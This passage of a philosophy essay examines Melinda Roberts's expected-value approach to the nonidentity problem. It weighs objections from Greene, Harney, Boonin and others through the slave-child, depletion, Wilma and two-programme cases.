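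Roberts invites the confusion when she writes that the couple will produce "some child or another" and then says "call it 'p'". This makes p sound like whichever child is born, and such a child is certain to exist if the couple sign, yet she goes on to give p a minute chance of existing. She can avoid the difficulty by making her claim about every possible child. For each combination of sperm and egg, refusing had the higher expected value, and p is one of those possible children.

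An opponent can still ask why we should use this description and not "the child who will be born if we sign." The best answer is that a description that assumes the outcome of one act is a poor basis for comparing that act with another. Avoiding such descriptions is sensible when making a choice, but this won't satisfy opponents who judge harm in hindsight.

### The slave child argument without the envelopes

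Roberts's argument about p does not depend on her diagnosis of the envelope puzzle. She published its core in 2007, using the examples of the thief and William's lottery, and her argument about the slave child takes no premise from her discussion of the envelopes. Even if she is wrong about why the 1.25m calculation fails, refusing still has the higher expected value for p.

Roberts has a reason to want that diagnosis to fail. Suppose it was already settled exactly how the couple would sign if they signed and how they would refuse if they refused, though they could not know this. She doubts that such things are always settled, but they could be. If settled facts must have a probability of 0 or 1, p's probability of existing would be 1 if the couple signed and almost certainly 0 if they refused. Signing would then have an expected value of 100 for p, and refusing an expected value of 0. Roberts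 could still point to B*, but she could no longer say that p's chances were equally small either way.

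## Whether the harm is large enough and which cases remain

With Roberts's numbers, refusing the contract had twice as much expected value for p as signing it. But the difference was only 0.00000001, on a scale where p's life as a slave is worth 100. A critic can accept her comparison and still doubt that so small a loss makes an act wrong. The philosopher Mark Greene raised this objection in *Utilitas* in 2016, using the depletion case that Roberts had discussed in the same journal in 2007.

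### Greene's objection

In Parfit's depletion case, a community can either conserve or deplete certain natural resources. Depletion would make the quality of life slightly higher for about two centuries and much lower after that. The choice also affects who has children with whom and when, so the people who live in the depleted world would almost certainly never have existed under conservation. Their lives are worth living, so depletion doesn't seem worse for any of them. Yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Parfit thought that this "great lowering of the quality of life" must give us some moral reason against depletion.

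Roberts treats this as a can't-expect-better problem. Conservation has the higher expected value for each of these people, by the same reasoning as in the slave child case.

Greene agrees that a consistent comparison of expected values finds a harm, and he works out its size. He puts the odds that a given person will exist in the seventh generation at 10⁻⁴², which is what odds of one in a million at each of seven generations would come to. Even across 10¹⁷ people, he finds a total loss of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ seconds of great wellbeing. We get a figure of this size if each person stands to lose a century, or about 3 × 10⁹ seconds:

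10¹⁷ × 10⁻⁴² × 3 × 10⁹ seconds = 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ seconds

If so small an expected loss is all that counts against depletion, the slightest gain for people alive today would justify it. The slave child case has the same difficulty. If the yacht adds a single unit to the couple's wellbeing, their gain is 100 million times p's expected loss.

### Measuring the harm by what happened

Roberts's distinction between risk and harm suggests a reply. If a risk becomes a harm only when things turn out badly, it is natural to measure the harm by how much worse they turn out. If a man fires a gun into the air with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting anyone, and the bullet kills someone, that person loses a whole life, not a millionth of one. Similarly, p has 100 and could have had 200, so p's loss is 100. Each person in the depleted world loses all the good years that conservation could have given them.

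This is a good answer to the claim that the harm is tiny, but it doesn't show that depletion is wrong. If we judge acts by their expected value, we may often take a very small risk with one person's life to give someone else a substantial benefit, even if the first person ends up dying. A careful driver who kills a pedestrian on the way to the shops may have done nothing wrong, despite the terrible harm. Greene could say the same of the community, since the risk to each future person was far smaller than any risk a driver takes.

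The obvious difference is that the driver will probably hit nobody, while the community will almost certainly leave billions of people badly off, though it can't tell which people. But to use this difference, Roberts would have to add up the risks to everyone who might have been among those badly off.

### Which people to count

Greene adds up the losses of the people who will in fact exist, but uses the odds they had before the choice. This may mix two states of information, much as the "no harm done" argument does. Before the choice, nobody can pick these people out from the far larger number who might exist instead. Once we can pick them out, their existence is already certain.

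Roberts's example of a lottery thief shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a million people each hold one ticket for a $1 million jackpot, and a thief takes half the money before the draw. William, who goes on to win, had one chance in a million, so his expected loss was 50 cents. If we count only that loss, we miss almost all of the $500,000 stolen. We get the full figure either by adding up every ticket holder's expected loss or by waiting for the draw and counting William's actual loss.

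Greene has a reason to count only the people who will exist, since Roberts gives no weight to what people lose by never existing. So the mixture comes partly from Roberts's own view, which uses the outcome to determine who counts and the agent's earlier information to determine the odds.

Greene also considers adding up the losses of all possible people. He objects that the harm would then depend on the number of eggs, since more eggs mean more possible people. That would be absurd, but it doesn't follow. In both of his variants, 10 billion people will live, and 40 good years are at stake for each. If each possible person has odds of 10⁻⁴², there must be 10⁵² possible people for those 10 billion places. With ten times as many eggs there would be 10⁵³ possible people for the same number of places, so each one's odds would fall to 10⁻⁴³:

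10⁵² × 10⁻⁴² × 40 years = 400 billion years

10⁵³ × 10⁻⁴³ × 40 years = 400 billion years

The number of eggs cancels out of this calculation, which is neither Greene's nor Roberts's. The resulting loss is easily large enough to explain why depletion seems wrong.

But Roberts can't simply adopt this sum. A total utilitarian gets the same 400 billion by multiplying 10 billion people by 40 years, without asking who they are. The sum of expected wellbeing over all possible people is the expected total, which is an impersonal value. PBA compares how each person fares under different acts and does not aggregate across people. If Roberts relies on the sum, she explains the wrong in depletion with the kind of arithmetic her theory was meant to replace. Without it, she has an enormous number of separate complaints, each of which had a negligible chance of arising.

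Roberts could compromise by counting each possible person's loss only in the futures where that person exists, then adding up those losses weighted by their probability. With 10 billion people under either policy, the result is again 400 billion years. The compromise differs from the total view when the policies lead to populations of different sizes. If conservation would also double the population, total utilitarianism counts the extra happy lives in favour of conservation, while the compromise ignores them. Roberts could therefore stay neutral about making happy people. She would still have to accept adding up small expected losses across different people, and explain when the sum outweighs a benefit to people alive now.

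### Must a person exist under both acts?

In a short 2019 critique, Jonas Harney argues that the relevant chances are even smaller than they look. He says we can compare how a person fares under two acts only if that person exists under both, so we have to multiply one tiny chance by another. If p has a one in ten billion chance of existing under each act, the chance that p exists under both is one in 10²⁰.

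This follows only if people who never exist have no level of wellbeing, as Harney holds. Roberts gives them a level of 0, so she can calculate each act's expected value separately, just as we can compare two raffle tickets without multiplying their odds together. Harney's underlying disagreement with her is therefore over the zero level, which Heyd also rejects.

Harney's second point is that each act leaves open a set of people who might come to exist, and later events select from that set. If the sets for two acts do not overlap, nobody could have existed under both. The sets clearly overlap in the slave child case, because B* leads to p. Overlap is harder to picture in the depletion case, where a long series of conceptions would have to turn out the same way in a society with a different economy. Roberts needs to claim only that no law of nature rules this out, which is plausible, but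 the community could not aim at such a future.

### Boonin and the risky policy

Boonin's book *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People* (2014) includes a similar case, adapted from Parfit. A wealthy society running out of fossil fuels chooses an energy source that raises living standards a little but produces toxic waste. Centuries later, the waste painlessly kills tens of thousands of people at the age of forty. None of them would have existed if the society had chosen the safe alternative. Boonin infers that the choice made none of them worse off, and he accepts what he calls the Implausible Conclusion, that the society did nothing wrong.

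In her 2019 reply, Roberts imagines one of the victims, Polly, and objects that Boonin compares only two futures. In one, the society takes the risk and Polly dies at forty. In the other, it avoids the risk and Polly never exists. In a third possible future, the society avoids the risk and Polly still exists and lives longer. Roberts says that including this future adds nothing to Boonin's story, because it "is just how the world is".

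Boonin could rule out the third future by stipulation. Roberts replies that this would make it a different case, in which the waste is physically necessary for Polly's existence, like a fertility treatment with a bad side effect. She thinks it would no longer be clear that the society did wrong. She may be right about the fertility treatment, but most people who condemn the risky policy have never thought about the third future, so its possibility is probably not why they condemn the policy.

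The mere possibility of the third future, in which Polly has a better life, is not enough to condemn the society, as one of Roberts's own examples shows. It is physically possible for a bystander on the subway to save a dying passenger by performing open-heart surgery, but the bystander has no idea how. Roberts says that calling for help and giving CPR is perfectly acceptable. The society was just as ignorant of how to play safe in a way that would lead to Polly's existence. Roberts therefore has to rely on expected value, and Greene's objection applies again.

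Boonin also tries to make his conclusion easier to accept. He thinks that because low wellbeing is usually a sign that someone has made a person worse off, we treat it as a sign even in unusual cases where it isn't. Roberts answers that philosophers who have clearly distinguished low wellbeing from being made worse off for decades still think depletion is wrong.

### Cases with no better option

In a can't-do-better problem, there is no third future in which the same person exists and is better off. Roberts answers that such problems are rare and that in the genuine cases the act may well be permissible.

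In the 2009 chapter, Roberts argues that cases with only two options are rare because procreative choices usually affect other children. A couple who have a child with a serious disorder may have less time and money for that child's siblings. If they protect the siblings, they may have to give the disabled child less care than they could have. Either way, some child is worse off than the couple could have made that child. By 2019, however, Roberts writes that cases with only two options "aren't really so rare". Her example is a couple who continue a pregnancy after genetic testing shows that the child will have an impairment, where the choice affects nobody else. Her answer therefore depends more on its second part.

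Roberts applies that part to Boonin's story of Wilma, who has a condition that would make any child she conceived now incurably blind. Wilma could cure the condition by taking pills for two months, but she doesn't wait. She has a daughter, Pebbles, who is blind and has a life well worth living. If Wilma had waited, she would have had a different child, who could see. Roberts agrees with Boonin that Wilma did nothing wrong, and asks, "How could we live without Pebbles?" Loving Pebbles is a good reason to be glad of her once she exists, but it gave Wilma no reason against waiting, since nobody knew or loved Pebbles then.

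Many people have the opposite intuition, which Parfit illustrates with two medical programmes. The first would test pregnant women for a condition that doctors can treat, so that their children would be born healthy. The second would test women who plan to conceive for a condition that doctors can't treat but that always disappears within two months, and would advise those who have it to wait. Each programme would lead to 1,000 children a year being born healthy instead of 1,000 being born with a disability, and there is money for only one. Parfit thought the programmes equally worthwhile, although only the first would make any particular child better off.

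If we leave the parents' interests aside, PBI gives us a reason to fund the first programme and none to fund the second. The same would be true if the first helped only ten children a year and the second still affected 1,000 births, which is very hard to accept. Roberts could reply that the 1,000 couples have a real interest in having a healthy child. This explains some of the second programme's appeal, but surely most people who favour it are thinking about the children.

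In *The Nonidentity Problem: United and Unconquered*, Smilansky (2017) denies that there are two problems. He uses arguments about individual contribution and the special role of parents to reject the separate answers that Roberts and Wasserman give to the two types of case. He thinks the nonidentity problem usually has a solution but remains an "existential paradox".

A variant of Kavka's story shows why the division can look artificial. Suppose that a ruler will enslave every child conceived before January, whatever the parents do, and that children conceived later will be free. A couple conceives in December because the ruler pays them $50,000 to do so. They could not have given this child a free life, yet they seem about as guilty as Kavka's couple. Roberts has a reply, because she allows that a person can do harm by taking part in what a group does, and the couple and the ruler together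 could have let the child go free. But she cannot give this reply if the child suffers from a disease that nobody can treat.

### Roberts's later versions

In *Dividing and Conquering the Nonidentity Problem* (2017), Roberts and Wasserman let a third possible world help decide whether one world is worse than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a version of this rule, on which one future is worse than a second only if someone who exists in the first does better in some accessible future, which need not be the second. With Roberts's numbers for the slave child, and q as another child the couple might have had, the futures are:

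| Future | Wellbeing of p | Wellbeing of q |
|---|---:|---:|
| The couple signs and has p | 100 | 0 (never exists) |
| The couple refuses and has q | 0 (never exists) | 200 |
| The couple refuses and has p | 200 | 0 (never exists) |

If we compare only the first two futures, the first is worse only for q, whose loss there has no weight on Roberts's view. But p could have done better than in the first future, as p does in the third. Roberts can therefore say that the first future is worse than the second, which would probably have happened if the couple had refused and had a child.

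This is an improvement, because most of us want to say that a world with a slave is worse than a world with a different, free child. But it makes the ranking of two futures depend on whether a third is available. Suppose scientists invent a treatment that could have given Pebbles sight in the womb, and Wilma declines it. The world with a blind Pebbles may now be worse than the world with a sighted sibling in her place, although both children's lives are unchanged. Many philosophers think that the ranking of two outcomes should depend only on what those outcomes contain. Roberts regards what the agents could have done as one of the facts of the case, so she can deny that the two situations are the same.

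Roberts adds a condition about probability that an act must meet to count as wrong, because a third future is so easy to find. She worked on this condition in two 2022 essays, *Nonidentity, Better Chance and the Value of Existence* and *The Value and Probabilities of Existence*. *The Existence Puzzles* (Roberts 2024) has a chapter on "the better chance puzzle" and goes further than the 2009 chapter towards a general theory. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Roberts defends nine substantive moral principles as solutions to five puzzles but does not offer a complete theory.

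Her revised Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, from July 2024, cites Greene, Smilansky and Harney as critics but does not answer them individually. She also notes that standard expected value theory has become more controversial, and says it makes no difference to her argument whether we use that theory or an improved successor. But it would make a difference if the successor ignored extremely small probabilities, a change proposed to stop minute chances of enormous gains from dominating every decision. If we ignored p's one chance in ten billion, signing and refusing would both be worth 0 to p, and her argument needs them to differ.

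### Rival solutions

Impersonal views avoid these small probabilities, and they treat depletion and the two medical programmes alike, because on these views it doesn't matter whether the same people would have existed. Their difficulty is the repugnant conclusion. Parfit (2017), in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, tries to resist that conclusion with a Wide Dual Principle. On this principle, an outcome is better in one way if it benefits people more in total, and in another way if it benefits each person more. Roberts objects that pluralist views of this kind don't yet include a way to balance their values, though her own theory has a similar gap when one person's gain is another's loss.

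Other philosophers still hold that the child is a victim but reject the comparative account of harm. Gardner's *A Defense of the Harm-Based Solution to the Non-Identity Problem* (2014) describes a non-comparative account, on which an event harms people if it causes them to be in a bad state. In Seana Shiffrin's example, a gold bar falls from the sky as a gift and hits you on the head, which harms you even if you are glad to have the gold. On this account, there can be a victim in both of Roberts's types of case, but its defenders must explain why causing a bad state is wrong when the person could not have existed without it. Boonin answers that nobody did wrong, which lets him keep both PBI and the comparative account. Roberts accepts his answer for Wilma but not for the slave child or depletion.
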